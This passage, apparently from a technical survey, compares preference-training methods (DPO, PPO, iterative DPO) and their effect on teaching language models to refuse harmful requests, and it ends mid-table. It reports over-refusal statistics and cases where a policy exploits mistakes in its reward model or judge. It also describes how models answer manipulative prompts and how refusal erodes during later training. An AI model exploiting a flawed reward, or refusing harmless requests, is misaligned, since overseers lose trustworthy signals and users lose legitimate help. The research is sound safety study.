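Here r is the implicit reward. DPO can widen the gap between two answers while making both less likely, whereas APO-zero explicitly makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers.

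| Source of the pairs | DPO, June 2024 version | APO-zero, June 2024 version | DPO, August 2024 version | APO-zero, August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.05 | 5.95 |
| Two answers from the policy, ranked by a judge | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 5.35 |
| Two answers from other models, ranked by a judge | 1.10 | 0.80 | 4.30 | 4.65 |
| Stronger model's own answer over the policy's | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

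The strongest evidence for CLAIR comes from comparing the first and last rows. In both, a stronger model writes every preferred answer and the policy writes every rejected one, but only CLAIR keeps the two answers similar. Training on fresh answers from the stronger model made the policy worse, while training on its revisions of the policy's answers improved it.

The gain of 7.65 points depends on the loss function. With plain DPO, CLAIR did no better than having a judge rank two of the policy's own answers. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly had difficulty with plain DPO on pairs that differed by one small change. Each figure also comes from the best of 18 checkpoints. The average gain across all 18 was 2.93 points for CLAIR with APO-zero on the June version.

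A large difference between two answers isn't useful if most of it is unrelated to quality. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that irrelevant differences may also make reward models less accurate, but they trained only policies, not reward models. Shen and colleagues found that choosing pairs with dissimilar answers helped their smallest reward model and made little difference to larger ones.

### Answers the policy would not write

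Pairs from other models give both methods little information about the policy's own answers. They create another problem for DPO if the policy is already better than the data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a policy that usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, trained on preferred answers worth 8 and rejected ones worth 6. Raising the probability of the preferred answers would make this policy worse. In the third row of the table, about 80% of the preferred answers came from models weaker than the policy.

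A reward model can learn from the same pair without this side effect, because it learns only that an 8 is better than a 6, and the policy doesn't have to imitate either answer. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer often isn't a good one, only better than the alternative. But the reward model also has to score 9s, and it may do so badly if it has seen only 6s and 8s. Lambert therefore recommends pairs from the current family of models for RLHF too.

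Replacing DPO's loss with a different one can reduce the damage. APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected answer's probability more. When trained on the pairs from other models, the policy gained 2.70 points on the June benchmark with APO-down, compared with 1.10 with DPO. But APO-down made the policy worse when trained on CLAIR revisions, which were usually better than the policy's answers. The developer therefore has to know whether the preferred answers are better than the policy's own before choosing this loss.

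### How much does the data matter compared with the method?

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, rank preference data first among four choices by effect, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 and averaged its results on 11 benchmarks. The SFT model averaged 56.8.

| Change | Average score before | Average score after |
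|---|---|---|
| Worst to best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 | 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, mean of five datasets | 57.7 | 58.4 |
| Reward model with 13 billion parameters to one with 70 billion | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Extra mathematics and code prompts, with the larger reward model | 62.8 | 62.4 |

In the comparison of DPO with PPO, both methods used the same labelled pairs. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, but choosing a better dataset raised scores far more than choosing PPO over DPO. Dataset size explains little of the difference between datasets. About 9,000 pairs from HelpSteer gave an average score of 58.0, and nearly 159,000 from HH-RLHF gave 58.1.

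The first row exaggerates the effect of label quality, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. The two worst datasets came from Chatbot Arena, and without them the range shrinks from 9.5 points to 4.8. A narrower comparison used UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI ratings. Choosing the preferred answer by its average rating across qualities such as helpfulness and honesty gave a score of 61.0, compared with 60.3 for choosing it by a single overall rating. This 0.7-point difference equals the average gain from switching to PPO.

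PPO limited the harm from one poor dataset. Training on the 2023 Chatbot Arena pairs lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO, but only to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers on that site preferred more toxic answers. If so, the labels accurately recorded what those people wanted, and we can learn little from the result about how well either method tolerates random mistakes.

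The order also changes with the goal. On a benchmark of school mathematics, the larger reward model raised the score from 53% to 58%, and using prompts from the benchmark's training set raised it to 62%. A better score on tests of reward models did not guarantee a better policy. Adding more datasets raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the policy trained against it fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

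The ranking comes from 2024 and mostly from one model, so it may not hold in other settings. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues found that renewing the policy's answers during training greatly improved DPO's chat performance. They didn't compare preference datasets, so their result doesn't overturn the ranking. But it suggests that renewing the answers, which Ivison and colleagues tested only as part of the switch to PPO, can have a large effect by itself.

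## How well does each method teach a model to refuse?

Both PPO and repeated rounds of DPO can teach a model to respond safely to almost all harmful requests like those in its training data. DPO on a fixed set of pairs is less reliable. In different experiments, it made models much safer, changed nothing, or made them refuse less often. It tends to work when each pair contains a refusal and an answer that complies, and when the model already refuses some of the time. Whether a model also learns to help with harmless requests depends mostly on what the labels or rules reward.

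A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it declines. Over-refusal is declining harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. A model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate but is useless, so a good test also measures over-refusal. Several of the experiments below measured only the refusal rate.

### PPO and DPO on the same safety data

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on the Safe RLHF data, a set of over 30,000 pairs in which labellers had judged helpfulness and safety separately. They needed a single preference per pair, so they chose the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

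The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to follow instructions using Alpaca, a public set of example answers. Some runs first trained this model to imitate the safe answers in the Safe RLHF data. The reward and cost models released by Dai and colleagues then scored the results. The safety rate is the share of answers rated safe, including both harmless replies and refusals. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, the Safe RLHF project's chat model, which would score zero.

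| Training | Safe answers, % | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after imitating safe answers | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8 | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, two rounds | 99.7 | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9 | −2.96 |
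| PPO | 99.5 | +1.69 |
| PPO after imitating safe answers | 99.6 | +4.47 |

The 44-point gap between plain DPO and PPO is a worst case for DPO, because the starting model wrote quite differently from the models that produced the Safe RLHF answers. Training it to imitate the safe answers first reduced this mismatch and raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points and PPO's by 0.1.

Removing some of the training pairs helped DPO further. When both answers in a pair are unsafe, the preferred one is only less harmful, and DPO may still teach the model to write it. After Xu and colleagues removed these pairs and the pairs of two safe answers, every remaining pair had one safe and one unsafe answer. Safety rose to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell by more than five points. Under their rule, helpfulness decided the label only in the pairs of two safe answers.

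The same filtering affected PPO differently. Without the pairs of two unsafe answers, its safety rate fell from 99.5% to 92.6%, while its helpfulness rose to +5.88. Evidently, a reward model can learn something useful from comparisons between two unsafe answers. When Xu and colleagues also removed the pairs of two safe answers, PPO's helpfulness dropped to −8.04 and the model often declined to answer, because the reward model was now trained only to judge safety and a refusal is always safe.

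For iterative DPO, the model that had been trained to imitate safe answers wrote new answers, and a reward model labelled them. Each later round used the latest model as its reference model. The first round raised the safety rate to 86.7%, compared with 71.8% for DPO on the original pairs from the same starting point, and the second nearly eliminated unsafe answers. As in Xu and colleagues' HH-RLHF experiment, the improvement reflects the combined effect of new answers and a reward model. In a later talk, Xu and colleagues recommended all three remedies to developers who use DPO: training the model to imitate the preferred answers first, labelling carefully, and generating new answers.

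Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but scored far lower on helpfulness (−2.96 against +1.69). With the older Llama 1 model, iterative DPO again had a similar safety rate to PPO (100.0% against 98.6%) but a much lower helpfulness score (−2.79 against +0.66). The low scores could mean that iterative DPO taught the models to refuse harmless questions, or only that they refused harmful ones curtly. Xu and colleagues didn't test over-refusal, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

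The choice of judges also gives some methods an advantage. Xu and colleagues didn't use the released judge models in training, but those models had been trained on the Safe RLHF labels, as had the reward model that PPO and iterative DPO optimised against. If the labels contain a consistent mistake, the judges and the reward model probably share it, and a policy that exploits it would still be rated safe. Plain DPO also learns from the labels, but it doesn't search for answers that score well. I am therefore wary of reading much into the difference between 95.8% and 99.5%.

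### How DPO can make a model refuse less

Even in the worst DPO run above, the model became safer. But Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that DPO can make a model less safe, even when every label favours refusal. The cause is likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely during training and the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair.

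Razin and colleagues showed this by asking models whether they agreed with a statement and training them to prefer one single-word answer to another. They trained each model on one prompt at a time. Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes". An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" became more likely to answer "No" or "Never". When the two words were opposites, such as "Yes" and "No", the preferred word also became less likely, but the words that gained most were mainly variants of it, such as lowercase "yes".

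A language model scores each possible next word by combining a list of numbers for that word with its hidden representation of the text so far. Suppose only one number in each list matters here, and it measures agreement. It is −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". DPO favours "No" over "Never" by moving the hidden representation in the direction of the difference between their numbers, −2 − (−3) = +1, which is towards agreement. If the representation moves by one unit, the score of "No" falls by 2, that of "Never" falls by 3, and that of "Yes" rises by 2.

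| Word | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.75 |

By the measure that DPO uses, training has succeeded. "No" was 8.5 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 23 times as likely. But the model mostly says "Yes". (The numbers are invented, and real lists have thousands of entries.)

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause the problem. They add up the model's hidden representations over all the tokens of the preferred answer, which gives one list of numbers, P, and do the same for the rejected answer, which gives R. The score, called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), is then

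CHES = P · R − P · P

where the dot again means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Take a refusal with P = (3, 1). If the rejected answer is another refusal with R = (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If the rejected answer complies and has R = (−1, 3), the score is 0 − 10 = −10. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

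They tested the prediction on two ordinary chat datasets by sorting the pairs by score and training on groups of 512. On UltraFeedback, the preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. How much wording two answers shared didn't predict the effect. The effect depends on how similar the model's representations of the answers are, so a pair that differs only by small edits isn't bad training data in itself.

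### Pairs of two refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested what this means for safety training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, each wrote two answers to every harmful prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. Otherwise, a general-purpose reward model chose the preferred answer. The researchers then used DPO to train each chat model on its own pairs.

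On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on new prompts were similar. The researchers did not try to keep the models helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the decline.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. As with "No" against "Never", training on such a pair pushes the model away from one refusal and, in doing so, away from refusals in general. Razin and colleagues found that training only on these pairs, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full data.

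The pairs came from the models' own answers, so they were on-policy when training began. Static data of this kind worked best for Tang and colleagues, but it failed badly here. Sampling answers from the model does not prevent this failure if the labels compare one refusal with another. However, Razin and colleagues used only one batch. In a further round, the compliant answers that training had made more likely would appear in the samples, and the judge would mark them as worse than any refusal. This may be why the iterative runs of Xu and colleagues kept getting safer. But an improving model will also produce more pairs of two refusals, so each round should probably leave out such pairs.

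As a remedy, Razin and colleagues tested discarding most of the data. They first corrected the scores for length, because representations tend to point in similar directions and a long rejected answer therefore gets a high score merely for being long. They then kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. A remedy from earlier work, adding a term to the loss that rewards imitation of the preferred answer, also prevented the drop but raised refusal less than filtering did.

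The filter mostly removes pairs whose answers are of the same kind. Xu and colleagues did much the same by hand when they dropped pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers, and DPO's safety rate rose by 24 points. Both results suggest that a few pairs with a clear contrast can teach refusal better than many pairs without one, and this is more credible because the results come from different models and datasets. But Xu and colleagues' policy became less helpful after filtering, and a model trained only on refusals of harmful requests sees no examples of harmless requests that it should answer.

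### When the numbers improve and the model doesn't

The opposite problem is a model that almost never refuses. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to make a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. In the most instructive one, on an earlier generation of the model, each pair set a good refusal against a harmful answer the model had given, which provided the clear contrast that the pairs of two refusals lacked. By the end of training, the implicit reward ranked almost every training pair correctly, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

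Likelihood displacement can't explain this, because the preferred answers became more likely. Their average implicit reward rose to 0.85, which at β = 0.1 makes a refusal about 4,900 times as likely as before. But the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment showed that a model can rank answers well and still almost never write a good one. The average margin over the rejected answer was 1.03, which is as consistent with a model that always complies as with one that refuses.

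Menezes and colleagues draw the same practical lesson. The training figures measure how the model rates two given texts, but its behaviour depends on how it begins its own answer. They blame the failure on the model's strong habit of complying and the small dataset. The test was also small, with only 16 requests. A model that refuses 17% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of refusing none of them. The other two attempts used pairs from outside sources, including one that trained the newer model on about 28,400 pairs, and neither made the model safer.

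Menezes and colleagues succeeded by fine-tuning the newer model to imitate 1,539 refusals, 280 examples of helping with legitimate requests, and 1,700 general examples. Before this step, the model had been safe only about 1–3% of the time. Afterward, it gave safe replies to 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

Over-refusal depended on the share of general examples in the training data. An earlier version with too few of them refused every harmful request in a small test, but also half of the harmless ones. Menezes and colleagues then varied only that share. As it rose from 10% to 50%, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%, while safe answers to the 16 harmful requests fell from 100% to 87.5%, a difference of two answers.

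Together with the results of Xu and colleagues, this suggests that a model that rarely refuses should first be trained to imitate refusals. DPO can then adjust behavior the model already has. PPO would face a similar obstacle, since it can only reward refusals that the model writes. Xu and colleagues' starting model, however, was already safe often enough for PPO to succeed without the imitation step.

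### The opening words

A refusal usually differs from a compliant answer in its first few words, and the rest of the answer follows from them. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO gives these words too little weight. Its implicit reward is a sum over all the tokens of an answer, so the opening of a long answer contributes very little.

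Suppose the preferred answer is a refusal of 12 tokens and the rejected one is a harmful answer of 300. DPO could widen the gap between their log-probabilities by 10 by spreading the change evenly over the harmful answer. Each token's log-probability would then fall by only 0.033, making the harmful answer's first token 3% less likely. If the program first cut both answers to 12 tokens, the same change would require a fall of 0.83 per token, making the first token 57% less likely.

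Xiao and colleagues' method, POET, simply shortens the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They trained two models on a newer version of the Safe RLHF data, always treating the safer answer as the preferred one, and tested them on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions. A separate safety classifier judged the models' answers.

| Model | DPO, % safe | DPO with POET, % safe |
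|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 45.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 78.3 | 87.3 |

The gains are large for such a simple change, but they don't prove the explanation, because POET both emphasises the opening and makes the answers equally long. Xiao and colleagues tested variants that separate these effects a little, using the Mistral model on AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark. Plain DPO scored 12.9. Cutting each answer to a quarter of its own length, which keeps only the openings but leaves the lengths unequal, scored 14.1, and a method that gives early tokens more weight scored 15.1. A method that reduces the effect of length without favouring the opening scored 22.4, close to POET's 24.7. In chat, at least, most of the benefit seems to come from equal lengths.

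Safety may be different, because refusals differ from compliance early in the response. Xiao and colleagues didn't run the same variants on safety data, and their safety test included no harmless requests, so some of the gain could be over-refusal. POET would also miss answers whose quality depends on how they end, such as a reply that opens with a polite warning and then gives the harmful instructions.

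### Whose refusals to train on

Developers often use answers from stronger models in their preference pairs, which can work well for general skills. *More is Less* (2025) compared several ways of building pairs for safety training and found that this practice made models less safe. Models trained on pairs of their own answers resisted manipulative prompts better than models whose pairs included answers from people or other models. Using a stronger model's answer as the preferred one gave the worst results. General abilities hardly differed between the methods, so a developer who tested only those would miss the harm to safety.

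Pairing an outside answer with one of the policy's own also lowered the training loss quickly, but safety stayed poor. According to *More is Less*, the likely reason is that when every preferred answer comes from another model, the policy can lower its loss by learning to recognise that model's style, without learning anything about harm. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw a comparable failure in general question answering, where training the policy to prefer a stronger model's answers to its own made it worse.

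This seems to conflict with another result from Razin and colleagues. Besides the models' own answers, they tried pairs from SORRY-Bench, which a range of other models had written and people had labelled. DPO on these pairs caused neither likelihood displacement nor a loss of refusal, whereas DPO on the models' own pairs caused both. However, the two experiments measured different things, since Razin and colleagues used plain harmful requests and *More is Less* looked at manipulation. A developer can also satisfy both results by sampling many answers from the model itself and keeping only pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies. This may take a great many samples if the model nearly always refuses or nearly always complies.

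### Losing refusal in later training

A model can also come to refuse less often when a developer trains it for something else. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured this in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, using OLMo 2 models with 1 billion parameters. After the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, the models refused an average of 88–90% of harmful requests across three benchmarks. The researchers then trained them with DPO on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, an ordinary chat dataset, and the average refusal rate fell by 24 to 38 percentage points.

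How much a model lost depended on the last text it had read before fine-tuning, which was the main subject of the study:

- with no extra text, it lost 37.8 points;
- after 500 million tokens of ordinary web text, 32.2 points;
- after as many tokens of text about harmful requests and how to correct bad answers to them, 24.0 points.

The drop in refusals also varied between benchmarks. In the version with web text, refusal fell by 11.7 points on AdvBench, whose requests are blatantly harmful, and by 51.9 points on the harmful half of XSTest, which pairs harmful questions with harmless ones that sound similar. One might expect this pattern from training that rewards helpfulness and never shows the model a request it should decline.

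GRPO can also lower a model's refusal rate, as DPO does. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train two of the versions on arithmetic problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and refusal rates fell by 6 to 18 points. The tasks and the amount of training differed too much between the GRPO and DPO runs for these figures to show that reinforcement learning reduces refusal less. In the DPO runs, refusal fell less when the learning rate was lower.

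These models had been trained on only about 49 billion tokens before fine-tuning, far fewer than a finished model. When Lu and colleagues started from a version trained on about 4 trillion, it still refused 99.7% of AdvBench requests and 84.7% of the harmful XSTest questions after DPO. Some of the refusals the smaller runs lost may not have been worth keeping, since the version that kept the most also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found little difference in how harmful the two versions' answers were. Still, Ivison and colleagues saw a 13-billion-parameter model lose over 24 points on safety after DPO on chat votes, so the effect isn't confined to tiny models. Developers should test refusal again after every later stage of training, even stages that seem unrelated to it.

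### Written rules in place of human labels

The evidence so far covers only whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), from OpenAI, also tests whether a model answers harmless ones. OpenAI trained models with PPO in each case but varied the source of the safety part of the reward. In one version, it came from human preference labels. In another, a language model checked each new answer against written rules about, for example, whether to refuse that kind of request, and the result counted towards the reward.

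| Source of the safety reward | Safety | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Rose greatly | Rose by almost 14% in human evaluation |
| Written rules | Rose substantially | Rose only slightly |
| Human labels and written rules | – | 16% lower than with human labels alone |

The version with written rules had the highest F1 score, which is high only if a model avoids both unsafe answers and over-refusal. All three versions used PPO and fresh answers, so the difference in over-refusal must come from the reward. This fits a result from Xu and colleagues, who trained a reward model only on pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer and found that PPO then taught the policy to refuse almost anything.

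The bathroom example shows how labels can mislead a reward model. A labeller who sees the request about a neighbour's front door marks the refusal as better, but the pair doesn't record why. From a few such pairs, a reward model may learn to score down any answer about getting past locks. It might then give a refusal 1.5 and a helpful answer 1.0 even when the request concerns a father locked in the bathroom. Labellers would have to judge many similar pairs, including some where refusing is better and some where helping is, before the reward model learned the distinction. A rule can state it directly. If the rule takes one point off for refusing to help someone who is locked in, the refusal drops to 0.5 and the helpful answer scores higher.

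OpenAI's researchers similarly suspect that a small amount of preference data isn't enough to teach a model when to refuse, and they found that using rules required less human-labelled data. A reward model trained on outdated safety data also led to a high rate of over-refusal, presumably because the labels reflected an older idea of what to refuse. When a developer changes its policy, rewriting a rule can take an afternoon, whereas updating the preference data requires buying new labels.

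Rules also have limits, because someone has to foresee the cases they cover, and the language model that applies them can misjudge an answer, which gives the policy a mistake to exploit. They suit refusal better than, for example, the tone of a condolence letter, because a company can usually write down which requests it wants its model to decline. A developer could also use the same rules to choose the preferred answer in each pair and then train with DPO instead of PPO, as long as the pairs include harmless requests where the refusal is the rejected answer.

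## Does trained refusal carry over to new situations?

A model that has learned to refuse one set of harmful requests usually refuses more harmful requests outside that set too. But the transfer is uneven, and the model often starts refusing harmless requests. DPO on fixed pairs is enough to produce this effect. In two studies that trained the same model with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning did best on unfamiliar requests, but in both it had other advantages, such as extra feedback on the model's answers.

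Suppose training has taught a model to refuse to explain how to open a neighbour's front door. Researchers can then test whether the refusal generalises along four lines:

- **New kinds of harm.** The model should also refuse to help someone read the neighbour's private messages.
- **New wordings.** It should refuse when the person asks about the door in other words, including manipulative ones.
- **New languages.** It should refuse the same request in Portuguese or Hausa.
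- **Harmless requests that look harmful.** It should still help the woman whose father is locked in the bathroom. Here the right result is that refusal does not carry over.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate can mislead even when a model doesn't decline everything. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. One model refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, so it answers 5 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 198 harmless ones. A second model refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones, so it answers only 1 harmful request but wrongly refuses 1,980 harmless ones. The second model would score higher on a test of only harmful requests.

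Researchers therefore add harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest has such questions, like how to kill a process on a computer, alongside harmful ones. OR-Bench is much larger, and language models made its prompts by writing harmful ones, rewriting them so that they only seemed toxic, and keeping those that a model was likely to refuse (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*). OR-Bench therefore exaggerates how often a model refuses in everyday use, but it's still a fair way to compare two models.

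Refusal carries over easily to new prompts because it takes few examples to teach. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the fine-tuning data, yet the model answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely. The model has to learn from these few examples what the harmful prompts have in common, and it can learn the wrong feature.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless words and phrases that happen to appear in the harmful training prompts. For example, if a dataset has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and the word "kill" appears in 40% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones, then 98% of the prompts containing "kill" are harmful. Refusing every prompt that contains the word therefore works very well on that dataset. If the developer replaces some of the harmless prompts so that 30%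 of them contain the word, the figure falls to 57%, and the model has to use the rest of the prompt to decide whether to refuse.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* does something similar. It extracts the harmless parts of harmful prompts and builds new harmless prompts from them. In one experiment on Llama 2, mixing in these prompts improved safety and led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests than mixing in ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Harmless examples apparently need to resemble the harmful ones closely to keep such refusals low.

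The same training can also affect two models very differently. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) applied DPO to several models using pairs in which the preferred answer was always a refusal. After training on close to 4,000 examples, Llama 3.1 70B refused over 20% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, while Qwen 2.5 72B stayed stable even with the largest training sets. The Llama model was also the safest tested, so ranking the models by safety scores alone would have put the one with the worst over-refusal first.

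### Leaving one group out of the training data

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested transfer directly by removing part of the training data. They built a benchmark of 43,961 manipulative prompts in English and Portuguese that ask for hateful text about 16 groups of people. Each prompt combines a hateful statement with one of 21 kinds of setting and one of four classes of manipulative framing. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, which agreed with human annotators 90.5% of the time. The defence rate is the share of prompts that drew no harmful answer.

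Across 14 existing models, the defence rate depended heavily on the target, differing by as much as 42 points between groups within the same model. Larger models had higher rates on average, but their rates varied more between groups. The overall rate was 2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and 16% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The larger version's rate was 31% for prompts about Black people, but only 7% and 8% for prompts about people with mental or physical disabilities.

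Brito and colleagues call this the "selective safety trap" and conclude that models memorise which groups to protect. Each group had its own set of hateful statements, though, so some of the gap may come from differences in how blatant the statements were. The conclusion also concerns finished models, and outsiders can't separate the effects of their training methods from those of their data.

The training experiment is better controlled. Brito and colleagues took a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and built preference pairs from the benchmark. The rejected answer was a harmful one the model had written, and the preferred answer was a refusal from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model with the best defences. They trained with DPO twice, leaving out something different each time:

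| Left out of training | Defence rate before | Defence rate after | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts about Native Americans | 0.32 | 0.73 | 60% |
| One class of manipulative framing | 0.06 | 0.39 | 35% |

They scored the first model only on the 2,000 or so prompts it had not trained on. The last column shows the drop in the share of harmful answers, from 68% to 27% in the first row and from 94% to 61% in the second. Static pairs can therefore teach a model to refuse requests about a group that the pairs never mention. The defence rate rose by a similar number of points in both rows, but the model still gave harmful answers to most prompts with the unfamiliar framing.

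This difference makes sense because the prompts about Native Americans used the same four classes of framing as the training data and changed only the target. Transfer to a new kind of harm, such as fraud, would be a harder test.

Brito and colleagues see the result as evidence that the model learned a general concept of harm. The model might instead have learned to refuse anything phrased like the training prompts. Every pair they describe favours a refusal, and they acknowledge that they tested no harmless prompts. They also didn't train a version with reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether training on answers the model generated during training would have made refusal carry over better.

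### Other kinds of harm

Refusal trained with RLHF also transfers unevenly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compared Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF, which uses an adjustable safety weight, with its own version, which uses a fixed penalty and a different cost model. Human evaluators read each model's answers to 200 manipulative prompts, 20 in each of ten categories.

| Category | Unsafe answers, Safe RLHF | Unsafe answers, fixed penalty |
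|---|---|---|
| Malware and hacking | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Fraud and deception | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Disinformation | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Privacy | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Physical harm | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Economic harm | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

With 20 prompts per category, the difference between 8 and 12 could easily be chance, but the difference between 2 and 12 is unlikely to be, so Safe RLHF left real gaps between categories. Both columns come from reinforcement learning, so a developer can't count on the algorithm alone to close these gaps. The better results came with changes to the cost model and the training objective.

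The results of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also depend on the data. *Beyond SFT* (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on several safety datasets and found that only one, STAR-1, improved safety consistently across harm categories. The others helped little or made some categories worse. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning generalised better and kept more of the models' reasoning ability.

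In a broader test of DPO, Liu, Yang and colleagues (*CompassDPO*, 2026) trained four models on about 27,000 pairs from a Safe RLHF dataset. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one labelled safer. They then tested the models on four other safety benchmarks. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers across the four benchmarks and two safety classifiers.

| Training | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters |
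|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 23.0 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| DPO | 22.9 | 14.4 |
| DPO corrected for wrong labels | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CompassDPO | 2.0 | 0.6 |

On new prompts from the training dataset, the Llama model trained with plain DPO gave unsafe answers about 20.5% of the time and the Qwen model about 13.9%, averaged over the same two classifiers. The rates on the unfamiliar benchmarks are only slightly higher, so on average DPO's safety training carried over almost completely. Results varied by benchmark, however, and by the stricter classifier the Llama model gave unsafe answers to 41% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful instructions, compared with 14% in the Do-Not-Answer benchmark.

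SFT made both models less safe, presumably because it taught them to imitate the preferred answer even in pairs of two unsafe ones.

The last three methods in the table are all versions of DPO designed for unreliable labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' correction assumes a fixed rate of mistakes, and Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, guards against the pairs with the highest losses. CompassDPO works on each batch of pairs during training. It first finds the few pairs that the policy ranks most firmly against the label, and mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

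loss = (1 − w) × L(recorded) + w × L(reversed)

CompassDPO gives the reversed label a weight, w, which is zero for most pairs and can't average more than 0.3 over a batch. If the policy's implicit reward favours the rejected answer by 3 points, the loss is 3.05 with the recorded label and 0.05 with the reversed one. A w of 0.5 averages the two to 1.55, so the pair has less influence. CompassDPO then shrinks the highest losses that remain in the batch towards a cut-off, because a few extreme pairs can otherwise dominate an update.

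Liu and colleagues also tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the hardest harmless prompts in OR-Bench, and it refused many of them after every form of preference training. CompassDPO led to more of these refusals than plain DPO did, though fewer than Dr. DPO. A harsher variant, which discarded the highest-loss pairs, made the model slightly safer but raised over-refusal further. This model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 8.6% with DPO to 1.0% with CompassDPO, but some of that improvement may come from a general tendency to refuse. Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't solve over-refusal.

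### How much data transfer needs

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, found that training for broad safety can use far fewer preference pairs if the pairs are varied. They pooled 259,000 pairs from five preference datasets and selected 30,000, or 11.6%.

Their method represents each pair by the difference between the model's hidden representations of the preferred and the rejected answer. This difference is a direction, and roughly describes how the pair would move the model. The program then looks for a set of pairs with strong signals and little repetition. For two equally strong pairs, a simplified version of the score is

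log(1 − k²)

where k is their similarity, from 0 to 1. At k = 0.1 the score is −0.01, and at k = 0.9 it is −1.66, so the program avoids adding a second pair that teaches almost the same thing as the first.

Zhang and colleagues measured safety on four benchmarks of harmful and manipulative prompts, as one minus the average rate of successful attacks.

| Pairs used for DPO | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters |
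|---|---|---|
| None | 0.746 | 0.616 |
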